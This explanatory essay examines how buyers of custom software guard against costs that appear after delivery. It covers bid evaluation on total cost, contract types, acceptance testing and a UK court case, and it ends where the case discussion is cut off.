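# How software buyers guard against costs that appear after delivery, and what carries over to AI-delivered work

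## Why software can pass its tests and still cost the buyer later

An organisation that needs software nobody sells ready-made usually hires a contractor to write it. The two sides agree on a price and on what the software must do, and the buyer tests the finished software and pays. The tests mostly check behaviour, such as whether the system calculates the right fee, saves the right record and shows the right screen. Later costs also depend on factors such as the faults the tests missed, how clearly the contractor wrote the code, and who besides the contractor understands it. A deferred cost is one that results from how the contractor did the work and falls on the buyer after acceptance. Programmers call much of it technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes slower, more expensive or riskier.

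Buyers can protect themselves against deferred costs in several ways, from warranties to contracts that require the builder to run what it builds. These protections developed around human contractors. Coding agents, AI systems that edit, run and test code over many steps, now do a growing part of the work, and some of these protections may not carry over to them.

### From specification to retirement

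Suppose a city wants a new system for building permits. It starts with a specification, a document that lists what the system must do: take applications, calculate fees, send plans to inspectors and record decisions. Contractors bid, the city chooses one, and the contract sets acceptance criteria, the conditions the work must meet before the city has to accept and pay for it. The contractor designs, writes and tests the system, then hands it over for the city to run its own tests.

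Acceptance is both a legal and a technical step. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the US government's purchasing code. The *FAR Overhaul* text of its quality rules defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised official takes ownership of supplies or approves services as performance of the contract. Once the city has accepted and paid, it can call the contractor back only on grounds that the contract or the law still allows.

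Most of the system's life comes after delivery. *Software Operations and Maintenance*, part of a cost guide from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), divides the later work into corrective maintenance (fixing defects that testing missed), adaptive maintenance (keeping up with changes in the surrounding technology) and perfective maintenance (adding functions that users ask for). The city also has to staff a help desk and eventually replace the system when it becomes too awkward to keep. *A longitudinal study of development and maintenance* (Davidsen and Krogstie, 2010) reports that, in a 2008 survey of 67 Norwegian organisations, systems due for replacement were on average seven years old. Krogstie's *Comparing Private and Public Sector on Information Systems Development and Maintenance Efficiency* splits the same survey by sector and gives an average of 8.76 years for public bodies, which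 outsourced about 40% of their development. Some systems last far longer. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) reports that the 11 US federal systems most in need of modernisation were between 23 and 60 years old.

### How the contractor earns its money

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum for a defined result, whatever the work costs the contractor. A contractor that expected to spend 900,000 keeps the difference if it spends 850,000 and absorbs the extra cost if it spends 950,000. Under a time-and-materials contract, the buyer pays for hours worked and expenses incurred. The hourly rate includes profit, so the contractor earns more when the job takes longer. The *FAR Overhaul* rules on contract types warn that this arrangement gives the contractor "no positive profit incentive" to control costs. They direct officials to watch the work closely and to set a ceiling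 price, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk.

Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), made fixed prices the default for US federal contracts, on the grounds that a fixed price gives a contractor reason to hold down its costs and deliver promptly. It does, but it also gives the contractor reason to spend less on careful work that no acceptance test will detect. The order also calls for profit to depend on performance, which helps with whatever performance an agency can measure. Which type of contract has served software buyers better is a separate, empirical question.

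### Three deferred costs

**Latent defects** are faults that were present at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have found. Cohen Seglias' *Latent Defects*, a law firm's digest of US contract appeals, gives essentially this definition. A fault that an ordinary test would have exposed is not latent, even if the buyer never ran the test. In the permit system, a latent defect might be a fee that comes out wrong only when two clerks edit the same application at once. Nobody thinks to test for that, and it may take a year of normal use to show up.

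**Code that is expensive to change** can be free of defects. Suppose one contractor writes the rule for calculating fees in a single place, and another copies it into forty. Both systems charge the right fee on the day of acceptance. When the city council changes the rule, a programmer edits one passage in the first system. In the second, someone has to find all forty copies and may miss one. Maintainability is how easily and cheaply people can understand, change and test software. Koskinen's *Software Maintenance Costs* (2015) cites studies from the early 1980s in which maintainers spent about half their time working out what the code did. The original contractor does not cause all of these costs. The University of St Andrews' *Increasing costs of legacy system maintenance* also attributes them to the mixed styles of successive teams, outdated documents, and the damage that years of changes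 do to a system's structure.

**Dependence on the supplier** means that only the firm that built the system can work on it at a sensible price. This can happen even when the code is well written, for example if only the firm's staff know the design, or if the city never received the source code, the human-readable text that programmers edit. If a new firm would need 100,000 worth of study before doing anything useful, the old one can charge nearly that much above the going rate before the city would save money by switching. Leaving the buyer dependent also gives a contractor a source of income, while leaving defects or tangled code only saves it effort.

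### How much of the cost comes after delivery

Only two of the eight entries in Koskinen's much-copied list support the common claim it opens with, that maintenance makes up more than 90% of what software costs. Both are magazine articles. One of them, *Leveraging legacy system dollars for e-business* (Erlikh, 2000), is about modernising old systems and was written by someone at a technology company, Relativity Technologies. The other six entries range from just over 50% to 75%, and they measure different things, since some are shares of a department's annual budget and others are shares of staff time.

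Davidsen and Krogstie give a more reliable estimate. They put maintenance at 66% of all development and maintenance work in 2008, excluding help desks and the daily running of machines. (Dividing the survey's two averages gives 62%; the difference probably comes from how they averaged across organisations.) Of the twelve earlier results they collected, one is 49%, six are between 50% and 60%, and five are higher. The highest, 79%, is a projection for 2010 that includes user support.

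Much of the disagreement between the Norwegian figure and GAO's comes from different definitions. GAO reports that US agencies typically spend about 80% of their IT money on operating and maintaining existing systems. The Norwegian share is 79% if it includes everything the departments did apart from development.

All of these are snapshots of a year's work across many systems, so they over-represent the systems that survive. Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017), a post by the software researcher Derek Jones, tries to correct for this by combining data on the costs of IBM mainframe software with data on how long such systems last. Averaged over all systems, including the many that their owners soon scrap, maintenance came to 0.81 of the development cost, or about 45% of the two together. But among the systems in maintenance at any one moment,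 about half had already cost more than five times as much to maintain as to build. A figure of 90% may well be true of some very old system, but it can't be used to estimate the maintenance share for a new one.

Jones's estimate also has weaknesses. According to an earlier Shape of Code post, it draws on five years of maintenance costs for 158 IBM systems and a 1991 questionnaire on the lifetimes of 95 Japanese systems. Jones also had to assume that maintenance costs the same every year. For a system that a city expects to keep, it seems defensible to plan for maintenance to be half to two thirds of the combined cost of building and maintaining it. The average is 45% when systems retired early are included. All of this evidence predates coding agents.

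Not all spending after delivery is a deferred cost. In the Norwegian survey, 30% of maintenance went on new functions, which the buyer would have wanted no matter how good the original code was, and 24% went on fixing faults. Bad code makes both more expensive, but the surveys do not show by how much.

### Why the city cannot simply pay for better code

A clause promising the contractor a bonus if the code turns out to be easy to change would be hard to enforce. The city's programmers might say the code is a mess while the contractor's say it is ordinary for such a system, and a judge could not tell who was right by reading it. Waiting for the maintenance bills would help less than one might hope. By then the council would have changed the rules twice and a new team would have altered the code, so either side could blame the other for the expense. The city would also have a motive to call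 good code bad, to avoid paying the bonus.

Economists call this unverifiable quality, meaning quality that the parties may observe but cannot prove to a court, so payment cannot depend on it. It is a narrower idea than hidden quality. The federal quality rules describe complex items as having characteristics "not wholly visible in the end item" and call for measurement and testing while the work is under way. This works when there is something definite to measure. Otherwise, the contract has to rely on what a court can establish, such as the delivery date, the list of functions and the test results.

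One might think that this does no harm, and that paying for the provable part at least secures that part. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why it can do harm. They modelled someone who divides a limited amount of attention among several tasks, for an employer who can measure some of the tasks better than others. A stripped-down case has two tasks. The worker puts effort *t*₁ into a task that the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one that the employer cannot, and receives a fixed sum *β* plus a rate *α* for each unit of the measured task. The effort costs the worker *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), an amount that depends only on the total. The worker's gain is then

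*β* + *αt*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task, *t*₂, to the measured one, *t*₁, raises the worker's pay by *α* and takes no extra effort. So if *α* is above zero, the worker puts all their effort into *t*₁, however much the employer values *t*₂.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers on piece rates may neglect their machines. Their general result is that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage with no reward for results.

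The result fits software well but imperfectly. A fixed price payable on acceptance strongly rewards passing the tests and does not reward maintainability. But an acceptance test is a threshold, so a contractor that takes less care has no reason to put the saved hours into more tested work and keeps the money instead. The result also depends on the tasks competing for the contractor's effort. Some care saves at least as much work during the build as it takes, because a tidy system is easier to finish, and a sensible contractor will take that much care unprompted. The contractor has reason to cut the care that benefits only whoever works on the code later.

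Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest alternatives to weak rewards. An employer can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. It can also let the worker own the asset, so that the worker bears the consequences of neglecting it. This idea is close to the economist Oliver Hart's later model of contracts in which the builder also runs the asset.

### The permit system in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The city will pay 1,000,000 for its permit system, and the contractor can build it quickly or carefully. Both builds pass the same acceptance tests. The quick build costs the contractor *C*, and the careful build costs 80,000 more. The careful build saves the city 60,000 a year for eight years, 15,000 of it on repairing defects and 45,000 on changing the software.

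| | Quick build | Careful build |
|---|---|---|
| Price the city pays | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Result of acceptance tests | Pass | Pass |
| Contractor's cost | *C* | *C* + 80,000 |
| Contractor's profit | 1,000,000 − *C* | 920,000 − *C* |
| City's saving after acceptance | None | 480,000 over eight years |

Eight years is a little under the Norwegian public-sector average, and the share of the saving that comes from defect repair, a quarter, is close to the share of maintenance spent fixing faults. The size of the saving is the most speculative number. If maintaining the quick build accounts for 60% of the combined cost, the city spends 1,500,000 on maintenance over the eight years, and the careful build removes about a third of that. That estimate may be generous, but a saving of just 10,000 a year would repay the 80,000 over the same period, before discounting.

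Jones makes a more serious objection, that investing in maintainable code is often a waste because so much software doesn't last long. The permit system would have to last about 16 months for the extra care to pay for itself. In the Japanese data, roughly 12% of systems disappeared each year. At that rate, the expected saving over eight years falls from 480,000 to about 280,000, which still clearly justifies the careful build.

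The contractor will still choose the quick build if its only income is the payment on acceptance. That payment is 1,000,000 either way, so the extra care lowers its profit by 80,000. Both sides would gain if the city paid, say, 1,200,000 for the careful build. But after signing at that price, the contractor can deliver the quick build, pass the tests and collect the whole sum, and the city cannot prove in court what it failed to get. A city that foresees this will not pay the premium, and an honest contractor that quotes for careful work loses to a rival that quotes for the quick build and describes it in the same words.

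A time-and-materials contract would remove the contractor's loss, since the city would pay for the additional hours. But the city's bill would be 80,000 higher, and it would have no sure way to tell careful hours from slow ones. Once the work neared the ceiling price, the contractor would again bear the cost of extra care. A firm that hopes to win the city's next contract may spend part of the 80,000 anyway to protect its reputation. How much it spends depends on whether the city will notice the difference before it next chooses a contractor.

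## Choosing the bid: lowest price, total cost and type of contract

The city's first chance to guard against deferred costs is when it compares bids for its permit system. Suppose the contractor planning the quick build bids 1,000,000, and a second contractor bids 1,080,000 for the careful build, with the extra 80,000 covering the extra work. The quick build wins if the city ranks the bids by price, but the careful build wins easily if the city ranks them by total cost of ownership, which is the price plus the discounted costs of running, changing and retiring the system.

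### Adding up the costs

The city starts by listing what it will have to pay besides the bid price. For software, these costs are usually moving the old records to the new system, training the clerks, hosting, licences, a help desk, repairs and changes, and eventually getting the data out and shutting the system down. The city can leave out any cost that would be the same for every contractor, since it cannot affect the ranking.

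Next the city decides how many years to count. A short period leaves out most of the maintenance, but a long one may include savings from the careful build in years after the city has scrapped the system. The example uses eight years.

The last step is discounting. A saving eight years away is worth less than the same sum today, because the city could put today's money to use in the meantime. If *r* is the yearly discount rate, *P* the price and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on the costs in each later year, the total cost over *n* years is

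*P* + *C*₁/(1 + *r*) + *C*₂/(1 + *r*)² + … + *C*ₙ/(1 + *r*)ⁿ.

The UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending has long used a rate of 3.5%. That rate excludes inflation, so future costs go into the formula at today's prices. At 3.5%, the careful build's saving of 60,000 is worth about 58,000 if it comes in the first year and about 45,600 if it comes in the eighth. For an equal saving *S* every year, the sum simplifies to

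*S* × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)/*r*,

which for the permit system is 60,000 × 6.874, or about 412,000. The example put maintenance of the quick build at 1,500,000 over the eight years, or 187,500 a year, so the full comparison looks like this:

| | Quick bid | Careful bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1,000,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Maintenance per year | 187,500 | 127,500 |
| Present value of eight years' maintenance | 1,289,000 | 876,000 |
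| Total cost | 2,289,000 | 1,956,000 |

The careful bid's price is 80,000 higher, but its total cost is about 332,000 lower because the careful build is expected to save 60,000 a year. The discount rate hardly matters here. At 7%, those yearly savings are still worth 358,000 before subtracting the extra 80,000, and the rate would have to reach about 74% before the two bids tied. The careful bid also stays cheaper as long as the city uses the system for at least two years. Even with a 12% chance each year that the city scraps the system, the savings are worth about 248,000. The comparison depends most on the 60,000 estimate, which nobody can measure before the system exists. If the careful build saved less than about 11,600 a year, the quick bid would be cheaper.

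### Turning cost and quality into one score

Most buyers also care about things they do not express in money, such as how well a bidder understands the job. A common way to combine these with price is to score both out of 100. The cheapest bid gets 100 points for price, and every other bid gets 100 times the lowest price divided by its own price. A panel scores quality, and the buyer adds the two scores using weights it announced in advance.

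Suppose price counts for 60% and quality for 40%, and the panel gives the quick bid 70 for quality and the careful bid 80. The quick bid gets 100 points for its price, so it scores 60 + 28 = 88. The careful bid gets 92.6 points for its price, so it scores 55.6 + 32 = 87.6 and narrowly loses. Even with a 40% weight on quality, its higher quality score doesn't make up for an 8% difference in price. If the city uses total cost instead of price in the same formula, the careful bid wins by 92 to about 79.

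The formula also means that a losing bid can change which of the other bids wins, because each price score depends on the lowest bid. Suppose a third contractor offers 700,000 and the panel gives it 20 for quality, for a total score of 68. The quick bid falls to 70.0 and the careful bid to 70.9, so the careful contractor now wins, although neither of those two offers has changed.

A buyer can avoid this by putting a price on quality. It announces that each quality point is worth, say, 10,000, subtracts that amount from each bid for every point the panel awards, and picks the lowest result. The careful bid's ten extra points are then worth 100,000, which is more than its 80,000 premium, regardless of what other bidders offer. The buyer has to say openly how much it will pay for quality, which is uncomfortable but probably healthy. If the maintenance estimate already reflects tidy code, the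 panel should not award points for it too, because that would count the same benefit twice.

### Running costs that nobody has to honour

The example has so far assumed that the city knows what each system will cost to maintain, but in practice it would probably ask the bidders. The quick contractor can then enter 127,500 a year, the same figure as its careful rival. This brings the total cost of its bid to 1,876,000, which beats the careful bid by 80,000, the difference in price. The contractor loses nothing by giving a false figure, because the city will be paying the maintenance bills.

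If the city used its own maintenance estimate instead of the bidders' figures, it would have little basis for giving the two bids different estimates, because it has no code to examine yet. Assuming 187,500 a year for both would add the same amount to each bid, so the bid with the lower price would still have the lower total cost.

A buyer comparing vans can test their fuel consumption before signing to estimate the fuel bill, but the cost of changing custom software depends on code that doesn't exist yet and on changes nobody has asked for yet. To compare software bids on total cost, the buyer therefore needs either evidence of what each bidder's earlier systems cost to maintain or a contract that holds the builder to the running costs it quoted. Without one or the other, a bidder who quotes running costs too low, through optimism or dishonesty, can beat one who estimated them carefully.

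### What public buyers must do

European Union law permits total-cost evaluation but doesn't require it. Under the 2014 directive on public procurement, a buyer awards the contract to the "most economically advantageous tender", which it may identify by price alone unless its member state has restricted this. It may instead use life-cycle costing, which can cover the costs of purchase, use, maintenance and disposal, and of environmental damage if the buyer can put a verifiable money value on it. A buyer that uses life-cycle costing must tell bidders in advance what data to supply and how it will calculate the cost. The European Commission planned to propose replacement legislation in 2026, but the 2014 rules apply until a replacement takes effect.

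The Procurement Act 2023 has governed most public buying in the UK outside Scotland since February 2025. It replaced the EU's "most economically advantageous tender" with "most advantageous tender". The government dropped "economically" to make clear that price need not come first. The Act allows buyers to use price, other costs and value for money as criteria, but does not require them to calculate life-cycle costs.

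US federal rules go further and restrict one kind of lowest-price award. Under "lowest price technically acceptable" selection, an agency gives the contract to the cheapest proposal that meets its minimum requirements and cannot pay more for a better one. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.101-2 Lowest price technically acceptable source selection process* (2026) lets civilian agencies use this method only if they can describe their minimum requirements clearly, would gain little or nothing from a proposal that exceeded them, and expect to need little subjective judgement in comparing proposals. They must also be confident that reviewing the technical proposals in full would reveal nothing else of value. The agency must determine that the lowest price reflects the total cost, "including operation and support", and put its justification on file. For contracts that are mainly for IT services,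 officials must avoid the method as far as practicable. The Defense Department follows separate limits under another statute.

A city spending its own money follows state and local rules instead, but the federal conditions are still a useful test. The permit system does not meet them, because going beyond the minimum is worth about 412,000 to the city and the lowest price does not reflect the total cost. However, the federal section gives no method for working out total cost, so an official could accept a bidder's maintenance figure at face value and reach the required conclusion without learning anything about the true cost.

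These limits came from a 2018 statute, and DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2021) added them to the purchasing rules. An overhaul of the rules that began in 2025 has so far left them almost unchanged, according to a line-by-line comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The overhaul also adds a method that puts quality before price. The agency ranks proposals by technical quality, checks whether the best one has a fair and reasonable price, and moves to the next only if it does not. This protects quality the agency can see in a proposal, but a proposal for custom software contains none of the software's code.

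The legal status of the new text is still somewhat unsettled. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), agencies have been applying it through class deviations (standing permissions to depart from the codified rules) while formal rulemaking continues. The White House budget office has announced the first of three releases of proposed rules (OMB, 2026). Sacilotto, Howard and Sizemore, in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, count four proposed rules so far out of a planned twelve.

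Lowest-price awards remain very common in at least part of Europe. Ganado Advocates' *ECA Report*, a Maltese law firm's summary of an EU audit, says that more than 80% of Malta's public contracts went to the lowest bid throughout 2011 to 2021. Malta is too small to represent the whole EU, and the figure covers every kind of purchase, including simple goods such as paper that buyers can choose without a total-cost model.

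The European Court of Auditors' audit *Public procurement in the EU* (2023) is mainly about declining competition, which limits what any award rule can achieve. The Court found that in 2021 Slovenia had the EU's highest rate of single bidding, at 73%. When only one firm bids, a better scoring formula cannot change who wins. At most, it might lead the buyer to cancel and start again.

### Why the lowest bid is often too low

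Some contractors overestimate how much work a system will take and others underestimate it, so a buyer who picks the lowest price tends to pick one who underestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse. It can happen even when the bidders are honest and their estimates are right on average.

Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers* (2013), gives a formula for its expected size. Let *w* be the winner's estimate divided by the average estimate, *ρ* the correlation between estimated and actual effort, and *s* the spread (standard deviation) of actual effort divided by the spread of the estimates. If estimates are right on average and both quantities follow a normal distribution, the expected overrun is

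(1 − *ρs*)(1 − *w*).

In Jørgensen's example the correlation is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual effort (so *s* is 0.5), and the buyer picks a bid at half the average. The overrun is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%.

If the average estimate is 1,000 hours, the winner has estimated 500. Only 0.3 of that 500-hour gap, or 150 hours, reflects a real difference in the work needed, so the job should take about 850 hours. The overrun of 350 hours is 35% of the average estimate and 70% of the winner's own. On a fixed price, the contractor then has to save somewhere, and the obvious place is work that won't be tested. A low bid can therefore lead to deferred costs even if the contractor intended to do careful work when it signed.

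Jørgensen tested whether low bids lead to more failures, using records from vWorker, an online marketplace where clients hired programmers and small firms. The analysis covered 111,487 projects with at least two bidders and a price of at least $100. A project counted as a failure if the client rated it 3 or less out of 10 or if it was cancelled after a dispute, and 28% failed. Among providers with equally good records, choosing a bid 25% below the average raised the odds of failure by 9%. That is a small increase, from a failure rate of 28% to just under 30%.

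Price-focused clients also chose weaker providers, and this mattered more. Jørgensen found that 22% of projects failed when the provider's record was typical of those chosen by the least price-focused clients, and 30% when it was typical of those chosen by the most price-focused. Yet low bidders were not worse on average, since the size of a bid had zero correlation with the bidder's record. Clients who focused on price probably gave less attention to the records available to them.

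Jørgensen, in *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* (2014), widened the analysis to all 785,325 projects on the site. Nearly all were fixed-price, the average price was $146, and 14% failed. In a statistical model of the 437,278 projects from 2001 to 2008, the odds of failure were 17% lower when the client chose a bid at or above the average rather than one at least 20% below it. The odds were roughly half as high when the client chose a provider with a low failure rate, and about a sixth as high when the client and provider had worked together before.

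That last result partly reflects clients rehiring people they already knew to be good, which is the point of rehiring. Public buyers are less free to do this because competition rules require them to give newcomers a fair chance.

A $146 job is much smaller than a permit system, although Jørgensen found the price effect stable among the largest 10% of projects in the earlier analysis. Adding the client's own failure record to that analysis hardly changed the price effect, which suggests that the effect isn't mainly due to unskilled clients choosing cheap bids. The more important limitation is that clients rated each job when it ended, so a system that worked on delivery but was very hard to change a year later would count as a success. The marketplace results therefore probably understate the harm from low bids.

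### Six builds of the same system

One small experiment, reported in Jørgensen's *Better Selection of Software Providers Through Trialsourcing*, did look at the cost of later changes. An 11-page specification for a database system, posted on vWorker in 2012, drew 16 proposals priced from $99 to $15,660. Jørgensen hired six of the bidders, all with excellent ratings and suitable experience, and had each build the whole system at its own fixed price. Every build had to pass the same acceptance tests. Afterwards, each provider estimated how long a specified extension would take, and an outside programmer judged how readable the code was.

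| Provider | Price (US$) | Errors found in acceptance testing | Estimated hours for the extension | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 | 20 | 2 | Good |
| B | 799 | 36 | 12 | Medium |
| C | 1,250 | 25 | 22 | Medium |
| D | 2,177 | 30 | 17 | Medium |
| E | 5,177 | 40 | 54 | Very poor |
| F | 5,684 | 27 | 40 | Poor |

The six systems passed the same tests, yet the highest estimate for the extension was 27 times the lowest. This is much the same problem as in the permit example, this time with real contractors. But the cheapest provider wrote the best code, and the two most expensive wrote the worst. Provider E seems to have adapted an old application, which left the client with about 19,000 lines of code, while most of the other systems had fewer than 3,000.

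Six providers are too few to establish a general link between price and quality, and the extension hours are the providers' own estimates. Still, the experiment gives clients reason not to treat a higher bid as evidence of care. A contractor may bid low because it is very good, because it has misjudged the job or because it plans to cut corners, and a client can't tell which from the price alone. Jørgensen admits that a cautious client would probably have passed over provider A.

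Jørgensen suggests paying several bidders for a trial piece of work and choosing between them on the results. None of the first 176 vWorker projects that used such trials failed, but clients who go to the trouble of a trial probably differ from other clients, so the trials may not explain the result. In a later field experiment, Jørgensen and Grov (2021) gave 57 freelancers a two-hour trial task. Among the freelancers they then hired, the trial results largely failed to predict performance on the real project. Jørgensen had earlier recommended trials of at least one to two weeks, so the two-hour task may have been too easy.

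The evidence above concerns choosing on price or on a provider's record. There appears to be no comparable study of outcomes for total-cost evaluation in software. Such a study would compare similar systems, some bought on price and others on total cost, and track their maintenance bills for several years. Without it, the case for total-cost evaluation rests on arithmetic, which is only as accurate as the running-cost estimates used.

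### Fixed price or hourly pay

The city also has to decide how to pay the contractor it chooses. The best-known evidence suggests that a fixed price is good for quality, even though the incentives described so far make it look bad.

Gopal and Koka's *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010) examined 100 projects by one leading Indian software firm and found higher quality under fixed-price contracts than under time-and-materials contracts. They attribute the difference to who pays for rework. If a programmer misunderstands a requirement on a fixed-price project, the firm pays to correct the mistake, so it puts its better-trained people on those projects. On time-and-materials work, the client pays. Accordingly, higher quality went with higher profit for the firm only under fixed-price contracts.

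*The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance* (Gopal and Koka, 2009) studied 61 fixed-price and 44 time-and-materials projects at an Indian vendor. Fixed-price projects scored 0.265 points higher than time-and-materials projects on a quality rating averaged from five questionnaire items, after allowing for project size, unstable requirements, staff turnover and several other factors. The study also covered flexibility, meaning the two sides' willingness to adjust terms such as payment, testing and warranties during the work. More flexibility went with better quality only under time-and-materials contracts, where the client carries more of the risk.

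These results weaken the usual suspicion that contractors can safely neglect all quality in fixed-price work. The better-trained programmers they assign to avoid rework may well write clearer code too, which would give the buyer some maintainability without paying for it.

But the ratings came from the vendor's own managers, who were rating projects they were responsible for. Gopal and Koka checked the ratings against defect records for the 46 projects that had them, and projects with fewer defects and fewer requests for changes did score higher. That is reassuring about quality around the time of delivery, but it is little evidence of what clients spent on maintenance years later, where the theory predicts the damage.

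The contract types were not randomly assigned either. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal and colleagues, 2003) found in 93 projects by an Indian vendor that uncertain requirements, team size and staff shortages helped explain which contract the parties chose. If clear, settled projects tend to get fixed prices, some of the extra quality may come from easier projects. The 2009 paper applied a statistical correction for this and got broadly the same result, though the correction is reliable only if it modelled the choice of contract properly.

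Random assignment avoids the problem, and Jørgensen and Grov used it in their field experiment. They asked some of the freelancers who passed the trial for a fixed price and others for an hourly rate, and hired eight on each basis. The hourly projects seem to have cost less, probably because people quoting a fixed price add something for the risk of underestimating. They showed no improvement in how the work went or in the software, but with only eight projects in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality in either direction.

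For the permit system, neither way of paying looks like reliable protection against deferred costs. The choice of contractor probably matters more, because six well-rated providers working at a fixed price differed widely on the same specification.

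## Acceptance testing: how a buyer decides the work is done

Whichever contractor it picks, the city will have to decide whether the permit system is finished, and acceptance testing is the procedure for deciding. The city can refuse to pay the rest of the price until it accepts the system, so the contractor has the most reason to act on the city's complaints before then.

### The procedure, step by step

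Acceptance testing begins with the acceptance criteria, which the buyer and supplier write long before there is anything to test. A usable criterion pairs an input with a result, for example that the fee for a 40-square-metre extension to a house is 310. "The system calculates fees correctly" is too vague to settle an argument. Other criteria cover speed, security and how many clerks can work at once, and some contracts add thresholds for code quality. In *Software Quality and Testing*, the IT expert witness Hooper (2025) also recommends checking how a system reacts to bad input, such as the word "Friday" where a number belongs.

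Large projects often keep a requirements traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the design that meets it and the test that checks it. The matrix matters most when something goes wrong, because the contractor has to repair a fault at its own expense if the table includes the requirement that the software fails to meet. Otherwise, the contractor can call the repair a new request and charge for it.

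The contractor tests first, starting with single components and ending with the connections to other systems. The city runs the last round, user acceptance testing, which Hooper describes as a few end-to-end scenarios rather than a check of every function. The city should write at least some of the scenarios itself, because a contractor that has misread the specification will probably misread it the same way in its tests. A contractor also finds it harder to tailor its software to tests it hasn't seen, a concern that applies to AI agents too. Under Boeing's *Computer Software Acceptance*, a standard clause for its suppliers, Boeing may add test cases to the supplier's own.

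The tests also need realistic data, which contracts often require the buyer to supply, according to Hooper. The buyer's security staff may then object to putting live records into a test system. If a city hands over its data three weeks late, the contractor probably has an excuse for being three weeks late too.

The contract then sets a test window, often about 30 days. A short window can miss whole parts of the system. If permits come up for renewal every January, a test in March will not show how the system handles thousands of renewals at once unless someone simulates them.

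During the window, testers sort each fault into a severity class. Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, the report of an Australian public inquiry, reproduces the classes for a hospital payroll system:

| Severity | Meaning | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1, showstopper | The application or a component does not work, and there is no way round it | Fix with the highest priority |
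| 2, major | A major function fails, or pay comes out wrong | Fix with high priority |
| 3, minor | A small part fails, but a workaround exists | Fix before release or agree a plan |
| 4, cosmetic | Spelling, alignment and similar faults | Fix when practicable |

The contract usually sets how many open defects are allowed in each class. Suppose the city will accept the permit system with no defects of Severity 1 or 2 and up to 20 of Severity 3. At the end of the window the testers have found four of Severity 2 and twelve of Severity 3, so the system fails. If someone then reclassifies the four Severity 2 defects as Severity 3, the system passes with sixteen, although nobody has changed any code. The contract therefore needs to specify who decides severity, as well as how many defects are allowed.

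After a failed test, the contractor makes repairs and the city tests again. A repair can break something that used to work, so the city should repeat the tests the system passed as well as the ones it failed. These repeats, called regression tests, take little effort if a computer runs them but are tedious for clerks to do by hand. A contractor in a hurry will suggest repeating only the failed tests.

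If a few faults remain, the city can accept the system conditionally, with a list of repairs and a date for each. This is often sensible, since a minor fault like a misaligned column doesn't justify keeping the old system for another month. Conditional acceptance works best if the city still holds back part of the payment.

Finally, many contracts treat the buyer as having accepted the work if it stays silent until the window closes, pays the final invoice or starts using the system for real work. Suppliers reasonably want such terms, because without them a buyer could run its business on the software for a year while refusing to sign anything. But the city might then accept its permit system by accident, because the accounts department paid a bill or the permit office started using the new system. Boeing's clause, by contrast, lets the company run, test and even modify the software before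 final acceptance without being treated as having accepted it, though few buyers have Boeing's bargaining power.

A buyer that stays silent can also lose the agreed test. *Software Development Contracts* (Tan and Wee, 2020) describes a Malaysian case in which the supplier replaced the agreed test plan with a checklist. The customer did not object and let the supplier install the software. It later complained about the missing plan, but the court found no breach.

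### What acceptance changes in law

Acceptance usually makes the remaining payment due, narrows or ends the buyer's right to reject the work, and starts the warranty period. Before acceptance, the city can send the system back and wait for one that meets the criteria. Afterwards it generally has to prove a defect, and it can expect a repair or damages instead of a refund. With a 90-day warranty, a city that accepts on 1 March has until 30 May to find whatever its tests missed. If the city accepted the system by using it live, the 90 days may have started without anyone there noticing.

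The standard inspection clauses in US federal contracts make acceptance conclusive except for latent defects, fraud and gross mistakes amounting to fraud, or where the contract provides otherwise. A gross mistake amounting to fraud is an error so serious that no responsible contractor could justify it, even if nobody meant to deceive. Boeing's terms for its own suppliers keep the same exceptions and add the suppliers' warranties.

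For deferred costs, the faults that the exceptions leave out matter more. A federal buyer that tests carelessly may have to pay for faults it could have rejected, because a fault that careful testing would have found is not latent. The forty copies of the fee rule in the badly built permit system would probably not qualify for an exception either. The system calculates the fees correctly, and anyone who read the code before acceptance could have seen the copies.

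### A buyer that complained but never rejected

In 1999, Hedley and Company, a small stockbroking firm in Lancashire, believed its old computer system would fail on 1 January 2000. That October it signed a £116,000 licence for InterSet, a ready-made package from SAM Business Systems, which had offered a money-back guarantee.

The contract set out how Hedley's could enforce that guarantee. Hedley's had 30 days from delivery to run acceptance tests, and it had to report any failures in writing and name the criterion the software had missed. SAM could then reissue the faulty part for up to 30 more days of testing. If reported failures remained, Hedley's could begin to reject the software within 90 days of delivery and recover its licence payments. If Hedley's did not submit a valid written report, the software counted as accepted.

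InterSet went live on 20 December 1999, and serious problems appeared at once. On 4 January Hedley's faxed SAM a list of 22 of them, but it never began the rejection procedure, and it paid the next instalment later that month. In February 2001, after a year of further complaints, Hedley's told SAM it was giving up on InterSet, but it kept using the system until it moved to another firm's service in May. SAM sued for about £310,000 in unpaid charges, and Hedley's counterclaimed for about £790,000.

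In *Sam Business Systems Ltd v Hedley and Company*, the judge found that InterSet had never been in satisfactory working order and that Hedley's had acted reasonably in abandoning it (Bowsher, 2002). Hedley's counterclaim still failed, even though the firm seems to have had good grounds for a formal notice. The acceptance criteria required the system to stay in balance at all times, and the expert witnesses for both sides agreed that they had seen its trial balance out of balance.

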